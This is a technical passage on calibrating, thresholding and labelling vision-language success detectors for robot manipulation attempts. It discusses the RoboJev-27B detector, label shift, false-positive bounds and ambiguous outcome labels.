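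Token scores also depend on prompt formatting. Wrapping the prompt in standard chat markup reduced the rank correlation between Qwen3-VL-8B's score and the passage of time in successful videos from 0.945 to 0.500. This test measured progress rather than success detection, but it suggests that a detector calibrated with one prompt format may not be calibrated with another.

Another way to get a probability is to ask the model to write one. This method doesn't require token scores, which companies often don't make available to users. Chen used it with GPT-6 Astra and three other commercial chat models. Findings differ on how good these written probabilities are. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two methods in two small models on degraded images. Token probability detected the models' errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, while written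 confidence did no better than chance. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites work on language models in which written confidence was better calibrated, and shows that which method does better can depend on how the comparison is measured, even for the same answers.

Closer evidence comes from software agents that operate a computer. *CUAAudit* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) had five models judge from the final screenshot whether an agent had completed its task and write out their confidence. Some models with comparable accuracy had very different Brier scores, and the open models tended to be overconfident. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that measuring accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring calibration.

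An engineer can also ask the question in several wordings and use the share of "yes" answers or the average probability as the estimate. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that models that score robot attempts often gave the same recording different rewards when the instruction was paraphrased. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step had the problem too. Averaging over wordings should cancel some of this variation, but it can't remove an error that all the prompts share. If the camera view doesn't show that the gripper is still holding the cube, ten prompts may all return "success", and the engineer would mistake their agreement for certainty.

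### Forecasts by the policy

Robotics papers also use "calibration" for the policy's own confidence. This confidence is a forecast, made before the attempt ends and sometimes before it begins. Zollo and Zemel mostly measure it before the robot first moves. They found that averaging confidence over reworded instructions consistently lowered calibration error, although the robot always acted on the original wording.

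*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) updates the forecast of success as the robot attempts the task. It compares the policy's internal features with those from successful demonstrations at the same stage, then uses labelled attempts to convert the similarity into a probability of eventual success. When the probability is low, the robot can hand over to an expert.

If attempts from the same starting position succeed six times in ten, the best possible forecast is 0.6, which has an expected Brier score of 0.24. A detector judges the attempt after it is over, when a ring, for example, is either on the peg or not. The detector is uncertain only because the images are incomplete, the instruction is ambiguous or the model makes mistakes. A Brier score of 0.24 may therefore be unavoidable for a forecast but would be very poor for a detector.

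The forecast is also specific to one policy. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that the forecast with the lowest expected Brier score at each moment is the policy's value function, which in this setting is the probability of success if that policy continues. Retraining the policy therefore changes the right forecast for a given scene, but not the correct verdict on a finished attempt.

### RoboJev-27B

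RoboJev-27B, released in October 2026, is an open detector whose published tests include calibration. Chen built it from JEV-27B-VL, an existing vision-language model. Training left the image-processing part unchanged and adjusted the language part through a small set of added weights. The model reads the instruction and all the camera frames in a single pass, then computes

$$p=\frac{\exp((z_1+b_1)/T)}{\exp((z_0+b_0)/T)+\exp((z_1+b_1)/T)}$$

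where *b*₀ and *b*₁ are small offsets and *T* is the temperature. In the released model the offsets are about 0.0001 in size, which has no practical effect, and *T* is 0.9.

Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides the logits by a temperature. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves it away. RoboJev uses a temperature of 0.9, which raises a probability of 0.90 to 0.92. For the successful ring attempt, the logit of "true" was about 4.85 higher than that of "false". Dividing this difference by 0.9 gives 5.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.995. A failed attempt at the same task got 0.022. With only the front camera, the successful attempt got 0.988 and the failed one 0.026.

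Temperature scaling can't move a probability across 0.5 or change the order of attempts, so it doesn't change the verdicts at that threshold or the AUROC. It reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one image classifier that Guo and colleagues tested. They assumed that the data used to choose the temperature came from the same distribution as the test data.

#### How Chen trained and calibrated it

Other models labelled 10,216 of the 52,598 training episodes (19%), which were videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each judged four frames, and Chen kept an episode only if both probabilities were at least 0.9 or both were at most 0.1. If a judgement from Claude Opus 5.5 was available, it had to agree. This filter removes many doubtful labels, but it can't remove mistakes that all the models make. It also excludes attempts the labelling models were unsure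 about, so RoboJev can learn little from this part of the data about when 0.5 is the right answer.

Chen also created artificial failures by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Some of these failure labels may be wrong, because a shortened recording can still satisfy a simple instruction. In training, each artificial failure had half the weight of a full-weight ordinary episode.

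To set the temperature, Chen tried values from 0.25 to 5.20 on held-out validation data, including collections not used for training. Chen chose the value that minimised the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the true outcome. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily.

#### How well the probabilities held up

Chen tested calibration on three sets of attempts. The last column shows the Brier score of a detector that always predicts the set's success rate.

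| Test set | Attempts | Success share | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, held-out attempts | 268 | 41% | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.243 |
| Unseen labs and robots | 459 | 57% | 0.148 | 0.162 | 0.245 |
| Clear community videos | 135 | 44% | 0.027 | 0.052 | 0.247 |

On the SO-101, the type of small arm used for the ring task, the probabilities are close to the observed frequencies. Much of this is due to fine-tuning, since JEV-27B-VL had an ECE of 0.114 on the same images. But the conditions were favourable, because six of the eight tasks also appeared in the training data, and some of that data came from the same physical setup. The community result excludes 65 further videos with unclear outcomes, and with only 135 attempts spread over ten bins, 0.027 is not reliably different from 0.032. Chen also looked at the test sets while developing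 the model, so all the figures may be slightly too good.

The ECE on unseen labs and robots is more than four times as high as on the SO-101. RoboJev's stated probabilities there were often too low. If they were too low in every bin, they would average about 43% on a set where 57% of attempts succeeded. An engineer who used that average to compare a policy on a new robot with one on the SO-101 would underrate the one on the new robot. Chen says the probabilities shouldn't be taken at face value on unseen labs and robots.

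Changing the temperature wouldn't fix this kind of bias. A predicted probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any value of *T*, even if 65% of the attempts given that probability succeed.

### When the success share changes

Calibration can also fail when the success rate changes, even if the detector and the appearance of the attempts stay the same. Suppose a detector assigns a success probability of 0.9 to 18% of successes and 2% of failures. If half of 1,000 attempts succeed, 90 successes and 10 failures receive this score, so 0.9 is correct. If only 5% of the 1,000 attempts succeed, 9 of the 50 successes and 19 of the 950 failures receive it, so the actual success rate among these 28 attempts is 32%.

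If the detector was calibrated at success share *s* and the new share is *s*′, the corrected probability *p*′ follows from the odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{s'/(1-s')}{s/(1-s)}$$

If the share of successes falls from 50% to 5%, the correction divides the odds of success by 19. A stated probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 9 to 19, or 0.32. A stated 0.99 becomes 0.84, and the stated probability has to be about 0.994 for the corrected one to be 0.9. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) gives an equivalent formula that lenders use to adapt estimated default risks to a new group of borrowers. Even an ideal classifier needs this correction. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), a calibrated classifier's reliability curve moved off the diagonal when the class shares changed,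 and a correction based on estimated shares brought it back almost completely.

The correction doesn't fix existing errors in the detector's probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that an error in the log odds stays the same size. If half of all attempts succeed and a detector gives a probability of 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, its odds are 2.25 times too high. If only 5% of attempts succeed, the corrected probability is 0.32 and the true probability is 0.17, so the odds are still 2.25 times too high.

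An engineer also needs to know both shares. The new share is often the success rate the detector was meant to estimate, so someone has to label a sample of attempts or correct the counted verdicts as described earlier. The old share can also be unclear. RoboJev's training data came from dozens of sources, and Chen weighted successes and failures to make them more equal within each source, so no single share describes the data.

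#### When the images change too

The odds formula assumes that the share of successes has changed but that successes and failures each look the same as before. A new robot, a different camera position or a policy that fails in a new way breaks this assumption. The detector may then score 6% of failures at 0.9, up from 2%, and knowing the success share doesn't reveal this increase.

AUROC can help test whether only the success share has changed because, as Tasche points out, it would then stay the same. RoboJev's AUROC was 0.993 on the SO-101 and 0.890 on unseen labs and robots, a drop far too large to be due to chance. The success share also rose from 41% to 57%. That rise alone would mean that a previously correct probability of 0.50 should now be 0.65, so the stated probabilities would be too low, as Chen observed. But the fall in AUROC means that the images changed as well, so the odds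 formula could correct only part of the error.

Another check is whether the corrected probabilities average to the new success share. It requires that share but no labels for individual attempts. Suppose a detector calibrated at a 50% success share gives every attempt either 0.9 or 0.1. At a 5% share, it should give 0.9 to about 14% of attempts. If it gives 0.9 to half of them, the corrected probabilities average 16% instead of 5%, so something other than the success share has changed. Passing the check is weaker evidence that the correction is right, because, as Tasche shows, many different adjustments produce the same average.

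The more dependable repair is to refit the probabilities on labelled attempts from the new setting. Platt scaling, an older method than temperature scaling, uses two parameters:

$$p'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a(z_1-z_0)+c)}}$$

Temperature scaling changes only *a*, and the correction for a new success share changes only *c*. Fitting both can correct probabilities that are too extreme or consistently too low. It can't improve the ranking, so RoboJev's AUROC on the unseen robots would remain 0.890 however many labels an engineer used.

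## Choosing the threshold

Even with well-calibrated probabilities, someone has to choose the lowest probability that counts as "success". Raising this threshold can only turn acceptances into rejections, so both the false-positive rate and recall fall or stay the same. Lowering it does the reverse. Many published tests use 0.5, which suits a group that considers false positives and false negatives equally bad.

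### ROC and precision-recall curves

The table lists ten invented attempts, five of them successes, from highest to lowest detector score. In each row, the last three columns show the results of setting the threshold just below that row's score, so that the detector accepts that attempt and every one above it.

| Score | Outcome | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | success | 20% | 0% | 100% |
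| 0.95 | success | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.88 | failure | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| 0.85 | success | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 0.70 | success | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.60 | failure | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 0.45 | success | 100% | 40% | 71% |
| 0.30 | failure | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.15 | failure | 100% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.05 | failure | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the detector accepts nothing, and ends at the top right, where it accepts everything. As the threshold moves down the table, each success moves the curve up by a fifth and each failure moves it right by a fifth. Random scores would follow the diagonal on average.

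AUROC is the area under this curve. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs, and the success has the higher score in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector accepts four successes and two failures, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. Raising the threshold to 0.65 rejects the failure scored 0.60 but keeps all four successes, which raises balanced accuracy to 80%. A threshold high enough to reject the other failure, scored 0.88, also rejects the successes scored 0.85 and 0.70, which cuts recall to 40%.

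A precision-recall curve plots the last column against the third. Unlike a ROC curve, it can go up and down, and it changes with the success share because precision does. The area under the curve therefore needs to be compared with the success share, which is roughly the area random scores would give. With its larger model, *TOPReward* reaches an area of 0.973 on a set where random scores would give about 0.54. On a set with 5% successes, random scores would give about 0.05.

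Because AUROC reflects only ranking, halving all ten scores would leave it at 0.84, although a threshold of 0.5 would then reject everything.

AUROC also doesn't show where in the ranking the mistakes occur. Suppose a second detector ranks four successes first, then four failures, then the last success, then the last failure. Like the original detector, it ranks the success above the failure in 21 of 25 pairs. But it finds four of the five successes before its first false positive, while the original finds only two. The second detector is therefore better for a group that can't tolerate false positives, but the original is better for a group that needs to find every success, because it does so at a false-positive rate of 40% instead of 80%.

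### Good ranking with poor verdicts

Chen's released results for 459 attempts on unseen robots show how much a detector's ranking quality can differ from the accuracy of its verdicts. The table gives balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Images per attempt | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 10 frames | 0.890 | 78.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 frames | 0.865 | 79.1% |
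| Robometer-4B | whole video | 0.818 | 59.8% |
| Cloudflare Clef Flash | 4 frames | 0.815 | 71.9% |

Robometer-4B and Clef Flash rank the attempts about equally well, but their balanced accuracies differ by 12 points, and much of this gap comes from the threshold. If recall never exceeded the false-positive rate (FPR) by more than *j*, the ROC curve would stay on or below the line recall = FPR + *j*, and the area under it would be at most ½ + *j* − *j*²/2. Robometer-4B's area is 0.818, so at some threshold its recall must exceed its FPR by at least 0.397, which gives a balanced accuracy of at least about 70%. Its balanced accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is at least ten points lower than at the best threshold for this set.

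RoboJev ranks the attempts better than GPT-6.1 Sol, but its balanced accuracy is 0.9 points lower. Its probabilities on unseen robots tend to be too low, so a threshold of 0.5 is probably too strict there. The difference is also small enough to be due to chance. Because the models received different images, the table compares complete setups and can't show which model judges the same evidence better.

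AUROC also depends on which attempts are tested. Robometer-4B scored 0.930 on the 279 attempts in *TOPReward* but 0.777 on Chen's SO-101 rollouts, although both sets come from the same family of small robot arms.

### Setting the threshold from costs

If an engineer can say how bad each error is, the threshold follows from the costs. Let *C*_FP be the cost of accepting a failure and *C*_FN the cost of rejecting a success. For an attempt with success probability *p*, accepting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*_FP, and rejecting has an expected cost of *pC*_FN. Accepting is at least as good when (1 − *p*)*C*_FP ≤ *pC*_FN, which rearranges to

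$$p \ge \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If false positives and false negatives are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, the threshold is 0.9.

The success share doesn't appear in the rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it. If the share changes, the engineer has to correct the probabilities before applying the same threshold.

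The rule gives bad decisions when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a detector assigns a probability of 0.9 to attempts of which only 80% succeed, and the loss is 9 for a false positive and 1 for a false negative. The rule accepts these attempts, for an average loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Rejecting them would give an average loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

With uncalibrated scores, an engineer can instead try every threshold on labelled attempts and choose the one with the lowest expected cost per attempt:

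$$C_{FP}\cdot\text{FPR}\cdot(1-s)+C_{FN}\cdot(1-\text{recall})\cdot s$$

Here *s* is the success share expected in use. For the ten invented attempts, with a cost ratio of 9 and a success share of 50%, the best threshold is between 0.88 and 0.95, which accepts only the top two attempts.

### Limiting the false-positive rate

The harm from each kind of error is often hard to quantify. An engineer may find it easier to choose a maximum false-positive rate, score a set of labelled failures, and set the threshold so that no more than that share passes. This method works whether or not the scores are calibrated. But it ignores successes, so the engineer must check separately that recall is high enough to be useful.

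The reverse procedure is useful when successes are easier to collect than failures. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes setting each task's threshold so that a chosen share of held-out successful demonstrations passes, which fixes recall, and then measuring the false-positive rate on separate failures and near misses.

#### How many failures to label

A small set of failures cannot show that a detector meets a strict limit on false positives. If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the probability that the detector rejects all of *n* independent failures is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When there are no false positives, setting this probability to 5% and solving for *f* gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*n*. With 60 failures and no false positives, the true rate could still be 5%.

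The number of failures required rises further if some of them pass:

| Upper bound on the false-positive rate | No false positives | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 failures | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The same calculation can set the threshold. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses it for models that look for errors in mathematical solutions, where the aim is to limit how many valid solutions the checker rejects. Applied to a robot's failures, the procedure sorts *n* failure scores from lowest to highest, puts the threshold at the *k*-th, and accepts only attempts that score strictly above it. For a maximum false-positive rate τ and a permitted risk δ of exceeding it, *k* is the smallest number for which

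$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\tau)^j\,\tau^{\,n-j}\le\delta$$

With 100 failures, a maximum false positive rate of 5% and a 10% risk of exceeding it, *k* is 99, so at most one of the 100 failures may score above the threshold. If the maximum rate is 10% instead, *k* is 95, so at most five may.

This guarantee holds even though the engineer chose the threshold using those same failures. If the engineer also used them to pick the best of several prompts or detectors, the guarantee no longer holds, and the engineer needs a fresh set of failures.

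A strict limit may leave no usable threshold. In the mathematical experiment, one method counted how many of 16 votes were against a solution. Under the 5% limit, a solution needed more than 16 votes against it to be rejected, which is impossible, so the method caught none of the 58 invalid solutions. A second method met the same limit and caught 45 of them. A robot detector that gives its maximum score to several percent of failures would have the first method's problem.

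The bound also applies only to the mix of failures in the sample. *CriticHack* (2026) tested detectors used as rewards in simulation. At a threshold of 0.6, Robometer accepted 1.6% of most other kinds of failure but 89.4% of those in which the robot had used the wrong object. A sample of sixty failures with no wrong-object cases could not be used to estimate the acceptance rate for those cases.

### Rewards depend on the low end of the curve

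As calculated earlier, if a policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the detector's false-positive rate must be about 0.1% or less for 90% of the policy's rewards to go to real successes. Only the part of the ROC curve in that range is relevant to this policy.

The range of false-positive rates that matters here can add only about 0.001 to the AUROC, so two detectors with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.961 could differ completely within it. Chen's test on unseen robots had 196 failures, so the lowest nonzero false-positive rate it could record was 0.5%. The test can't distinguish a detector that would work for this policy from one that wouldn't.

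Research on language models has reached a similar result. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, studied rejection sampling, in which a model generates answers until a verifier accepts one. They proved that the shape of the verifier's ROC curve determines the accuracy of the accepted answers, and that results at high compute generally can't be predicted from results at low compute. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, describe the curve near zero false positives as the limit on attainable accuracy. A group that can generate many answers can use a very strict threshold, but tests at a looser threshold are weak evidence of how the verifier performs at the strict one.

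As a policy improves, more of the curve becomes usable. When half of the attempts succeed, a detector with full recall could accept up to 11% of failures and still reach 90% precision. A threshold that is too strict can then do more harm than good, because the policy gets no reward for many real successes.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained a simulated robot policy using rewards from learned success models. With a model whose recall was about 98%, the policy's success rate rose from about 55% to 70% in the first 300 to 350 updates, even as the model's false-positive rate climbed from 8% towards 30%. Further training made the policy worse. With another model, whose recall was 70–80% and whose false-positive rate was 10–20%, the policy didn't improve in 200 updates.

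Zhang and colleagues conclude that a very low false-positive rate is neither necessary nor sufficient. The first run supports the claim that it isn't necessary for a policy that already succeeds often. The comparison between the models is weaker evidence about recall, because the high-recall model also started with the lower false-positive rate and was trained on different data. Neither run tested a policy that rarely succeeds.

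### Choosing a rule for each use

When the detector's output is used as a reward, it is safer to choose the threshold by limiting the false-positive rate, and to base that limit on the policy's current success rate. The engineer also needs to check how many successes the detector still recognizes at that threshold. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 1,000 attempts and recall is 40%, it gets about four correct rewards to learn from.

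#### Filtering data

A data filter can usually be strict because replacing a rejected success takes only another attempt. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) looks for failures among simulated attempts already marked as successes. Its main measure for filtering is specificity, the share of real failures caught. The cost rule also works if the group can say how much a bad demonstration harms the policy compared with losing a good one.

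Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe such a filter in *VLAW*. They improved a robot policy on five kinds of task, including stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, partly with attempts generated by a video model. A Qwen3-VL-4B model fine-tuned on labelled real rollouts judged each attempt from 16 frames. The researchers checked its judgments against 40 attempts they had labelled by hand. When the model answered simply yes or no, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, so about a third of the accepted attempts were failures.

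They then accepted an attempt only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and reported that this greatly reduced false positives. The check supports a stricter threshold, but it is too small to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if all 18 failures had been rejected, the true rate could have been as high as 15%. The policy's average success rate rose from 46% to 87% over two rounds of training, compared with 75% when it was trained only on successful real attempts. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

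*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also chose the threshold for its reward classifier in validation experiments, and reports an F1 above 0.95 on every task. With equal numbers of successes and failures, a classifier with an F1 of 0.95 could still accept about 10% of failures.

#### Estimating a success rate

A success-rate estimate depends on the total rather than any single verdict, so neither a cost rule nor a strict limit suits it. If the probabilities are calibrated for the new attempts, the engineer can average them without choosing a threshold. Otherwise, the engineer can choose the threshold with the largest difference between recall and the false-positive rate, then correct the count as described earlier. A strict threshold makes the correction less precise because it reduces this difference, which in the ten-attempt example falls from 0.6 at a threshold of 0.65 to 0.4 at 0.9.

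#### Deciding whether to retry

The cost rule suits retry decisions best because the losses from each type of error can often be measured. If an unnecessary retry takes 30 seconds and continuing after a failed step wastes 300 seconds, the threshold is 300/(300 + 30), or about 0.91.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested the effects of false positives and false negatives in a system where a vision-language model gives a robot one command after another. The researchers corrupted the success verdicts at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. False positives became very damaging as the rate rose, probably because the system moved on before a command was complete. False negatives did moderate harm, but the experiment generated each one independently. A real detector that misses a success may keep missing it while the scene stays the same, so the robot could remain stuck on a finished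 step.

A limit on retries also reduces the harm from false positives. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies language models that generate answers until a verifier accepts one, and shows that false positives reduce the success rate by at most the number of tries times the false-positive rate. Suppose each of a robot's tries succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. With up to three tries, the robot ends with a success that the detector accepts 59% of the time, compared with 61% without false positives. With unlimited tries, the figures are 89% and 100%.

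### Moving a threshold to another robot

A new robot can change both the detector's scores and the share of attempts that succeed, so an engineer who copies a threshold from another robot can't assume it will keep the error rates that justified it. The detector may label too many failures as successes.

A threshold can also be too strict. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trained a success classifier on ten expert demonstrations from each group of tasks and used the same demonstrations to choose a threshold of 0.9. Almost none of the policy's own attempts passed, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.5 for reinforcement learning. The policy then received rewards more often, but the researchers had no labelled attempts from it, so they couldn't choose 0.5 based on error rates.

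Chen recommends collecting labelled validation data from the new setting before choosing a threshold. If the policy fails half the time, about 120 attempts provide 60 failures. At the ten seconds of active work per attempt reported for *ArmnetBench v0.1*, this takes 20 minutes of active work. Bounding the false-positive rate at 1% would require about 600 attempts and 100 minutes of active work, even if the detector made no mistakes on the failures.

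Like refitting the probabilities, choosing a new threshold can't improve the ranking. The area under a ROC curve is at least recall times specificity at any threshold. A balanced accuracy of 95.2%, which RoboJev reached on the SO-101, therefore requires an AUROC of at least 0.904, however the errors are split between false positives and false negatives. RoboJev's AUROC on the unseen robots was 0.890, so no single threshold could have reached 95.2% there.

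## Ambiguous end states and disputed labels

Error rates, thresholds and calibration curves all depend on reference labels that record whether each test attempt succeeded. For some attempts nobody knows the correct label, and for others two careful people disagree about it. Four problems can cause this.

An attempt can have a definite outcome that the recording doesn't show. A fully seated peg and one that stopped a millimetre short can look identical from the front. Chen also mentions wrist-camera videos that never show the target, videos that end too early, and spills or touches that happen between two sampled frames.

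An instruction may not specify exactly what counts as success. Suppose a robot is told to put a toy in a drawer and leaves it at the drawer's opening. People who can all see where the toy is may still disagree about whether it is "in" the drawer.

An attempt may end with the task only partly done. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) describes a simulated task in which a robot stacks three bowls and then returns its arms to their starting position. The benchmark gives 100 points for the complete task and 15 for stacking two bowls. In one attempt, the robot stacked all three bowls upright but didn't return its arms, and also got 15 points.

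A robot may also complete the task and then undo it. Mensah and Kress-Gazit took 47 simulated attempts at putting two mugs on two plates, all of which the benchmark had counted as successes, and let the policy run for one more second. The goal held throughout that second in only 16 attempts. In one of the others, a mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again. Some of these 31 attempts may have recovered later, so they may not all be failures. But a detector shown the extra second could rightly reject some attempts that the benchmark counts as successes.

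### Which remedies work

| Problem | Another camera | A written criterion | A third label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding fact out of view | Often solves it | No help | Marks the attempt as unknown |
| Criterion left open | No help | Solves it | Marks the dispute without settling it |
| Task partly done | Rarely helps | Solves it if it says how much is enough | Preserves the difference from a complete failure |
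| Done, then undone | Helps only if it filmed the end | Solves it if it says when the goal must hold | Rarely needed |

*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much a written criterion helps. People labelled 6,500 attempts at 65 household actions in the RoboCasa365 simulator. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the conditions for success, then checked them against three camera views of the final second. When it wrote the conditions from the instruction alone, its verdicts agreed with the human labels on 82.5% of attempts. It sometimes invented requirements, such as closing a cabinet door that had been open from the start, and it rejected 17.8% of the successes.

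Showing the model the initial scene and the target object before it wrote the conditions raised agreement to 87.9%. Adding a generated picture of the finished task, again only for writing the conditions, raised it to 96.8%. When the model could also see that picture while judging the outcome, agreement fell to 90.4%, with more errors of both kinds. The picture shows only one of many acceptable results, so it is a poor standard for judging an attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, agreed with people on 86.1% of attempts when it judged directly and 96.9% when it used the full procedure.

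Most of the remaining errors were about whether an appliance had started or a door had closed completely, where the gripper hid the contact or the gap was a few millimetres wide. Another camera can help in these cases, though better wording can't. The detector has to use the added view, which the model that accepted the ungrasped grapes failed to do.

A precise written criterion can also fit the instruction badly. In the two-mug task, each mug's centre has to be less than 30 mm from its plate's centre. One policy succeeded in all 50 attempts and another in 45. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that the five failures were all within 4 mm of the limit, with both mugs resting on their plates. A person judging by the instruction would have scored the two policies equally.

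Tests also differ on when the goal must be met. Chen requires the task to be complete at the end of the attempt. Navasardyan and colleagues, for one of their sources, counted an attempt as failed if any frame was marked as an "anomaly". A robot that knocked over a cup and then set it upright could therefore succeed under Chen's rule and fail under the other.

A third label works best for partly completed tasks. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, operators could label an attempt successful, suboptimal or failed. In *SC3-Eval* (2026), annotators instead judge separately whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it. Finer labels need not be less reliable than a yes or no. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), experts graded how well a robot had carried out its task, and their grades had a rank correlation of 0.91 with one another. The success label's rank correlation with the experts'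 combined grade was only 0.53. But execution quality is different from task completion, and a group that needs a binary reward still has to choose a threshold for the grade.

### Leaving unclear attempts out

Chen had one annotator label 200 community videos, each from a different dataset. The annotator found 65 (32.5%) unclear. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135, which gives the published accuracy of 93.3%.

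RoboJev's accuracy on the full set would be 63% (126/200) if it were wrong on all 65 unclear videos, 95.5% (191/200) if it were right on all of them, and about 79% if it guessed at random on them. Chen doesn't extend the 93.3% to the full set. The public release includes the unclear videos.

The unclear videos matter even more for comparisons between models. RoboJev and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one video on the 135 clear ones. The model that does better on the other 65 would probably be better overall, but the test can't show which one that is. A second annotator might also have called fewer videos unclear, or different ones. Chen had no second set of labels to check this.

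Navasardyan and colleagues left out attempts with intermediate outcomes from three of their sources: those labeled "suboptimal" in ArmnetBench, those scored 4 out of 5 in RoboReward, and those marked as partial progress in Robometer. They also inspected about a quarter of their benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

Removing ambiguous attempts from a test set probably raises a detector's scores, because near misses are the failures that look most like successes. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts, with 100 successes, 700 obvious failures and 200 near misses that count as failures. A detector accepts 90% of the successes, 5% of the obvious failures and 40% of the near misses. Without the near misses, its precision would be 90/125, or 72%. In use, it would also accept 80 near misses, and its precision would be 90/205, or 44%. Removing near misses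 can also make calibration look too good, because the test loses many of the attempts for which a probability near 0.5 would be sensible.

There is still a good case for excluding some attempts. If nobody knows the outcome, the label is little better than random, and every detector will score about 50% on those attempts. If a third of the labels were random, a real difference of 10 points between two detectors would shrink to less than 7. Navasardyan and colleagues also had to combine sources whose intermediate categories mean different things, and no common rule converts "suboptimal" and "partial progress" into the same yes or no.

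This argument is much stronger for hidden outcomes than for near misses. Under a strict criterion, an attempt with a RoboReward score of 4 is a failure, and a useful one to test. An evaluator can compute the main score on clear attempts and report the acceptance rate on near misses alongside it. *ManipScope* (2026), which tests whether policies choose the object named in the instruction, similarly gives no credit for an ambiguous choice but reports it separately from choosing the wrong object.

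### How often people disagree

Du and colleagues used majority votes as labels. Human balanced accuracy in their simulated household was about 88%, because raters disagreed with one another. Their detector reached 83.4% on new recordings of the kind it was trained on, which is less than five points below the human figure and almost 17 below 100%.

The agreement between two people gives a rough ceiling for a detector's score. If each person mislabels a share *e* of attempts, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share

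$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

of attempts. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, a second annotator relabelled 1,000 attempts and matched the original label on 95.4% of them. That corresponds to an *e* of about 2.4%, so even a perfect detector would score only about 97.6% against the original labels. Their best result with Qwen3-VL-8B, 96.8%, is above the agreement between the two people but below this ceiling. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the agreement between two people suffers from the mistakes of both.

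The ceiling is reliable only to the extent that the annotators' errors are independent. If a gripper hides the same gap from both annotators, they may make the same mistake, which raises their agreement without making the labels more accurate.

Agreement also depends on the task and on the instructions to annotators. Lyu and colleagues' annotators followed a fixed set of criteria. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) studied software agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs they both judged. By the same formula, the ceiling is about 94%. The experts discussed disputed runs until they agreed on a label.

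A majority vote is good at removing careless mistakes. If three raters each err independently on 10% of attempts, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Voting helps less when the success criterion is ambiguous. If two of three raters think a toy at the drawer's mouth is "in" the drawer, the label is "success", just as if all three had agreed. Keeping the individual votes requires no extra labeling and lets an evaluator check whether the detector's probabilities are closer to 0.5 on attempts that divided the raters.

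### Errors in labels from rules and sensors

Rule-based labels avoid disagreement between human labelers, but they can also be wrong. RoboCasa365's own success checks read the exact positions of objects from the simulator. Lyu and colleagues found that these checks accepted 22.3% of the attempts people called failures and rejected 37.2% of those people called successes. One check passed a mug lying on its side under a coffee dispenser, because it tested only whether the mug was near the dispenser and the gripper was away from it. Another passed a robot that had turned the heat up when told to lower it, because the knob was still in the low range.

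Such errors can change which policy looks best. Among four other policies, the simulator's checks ranked RLDX-1 second, with a 70% success rate, while the procedure with written conditions ranked it last, with 40%. The two methods disagreed on 8,677 attempts across the four policies. Annotators who didn't know either verdict reviewed all of these attempts and sided with the written conditions in 95.4% of cases.

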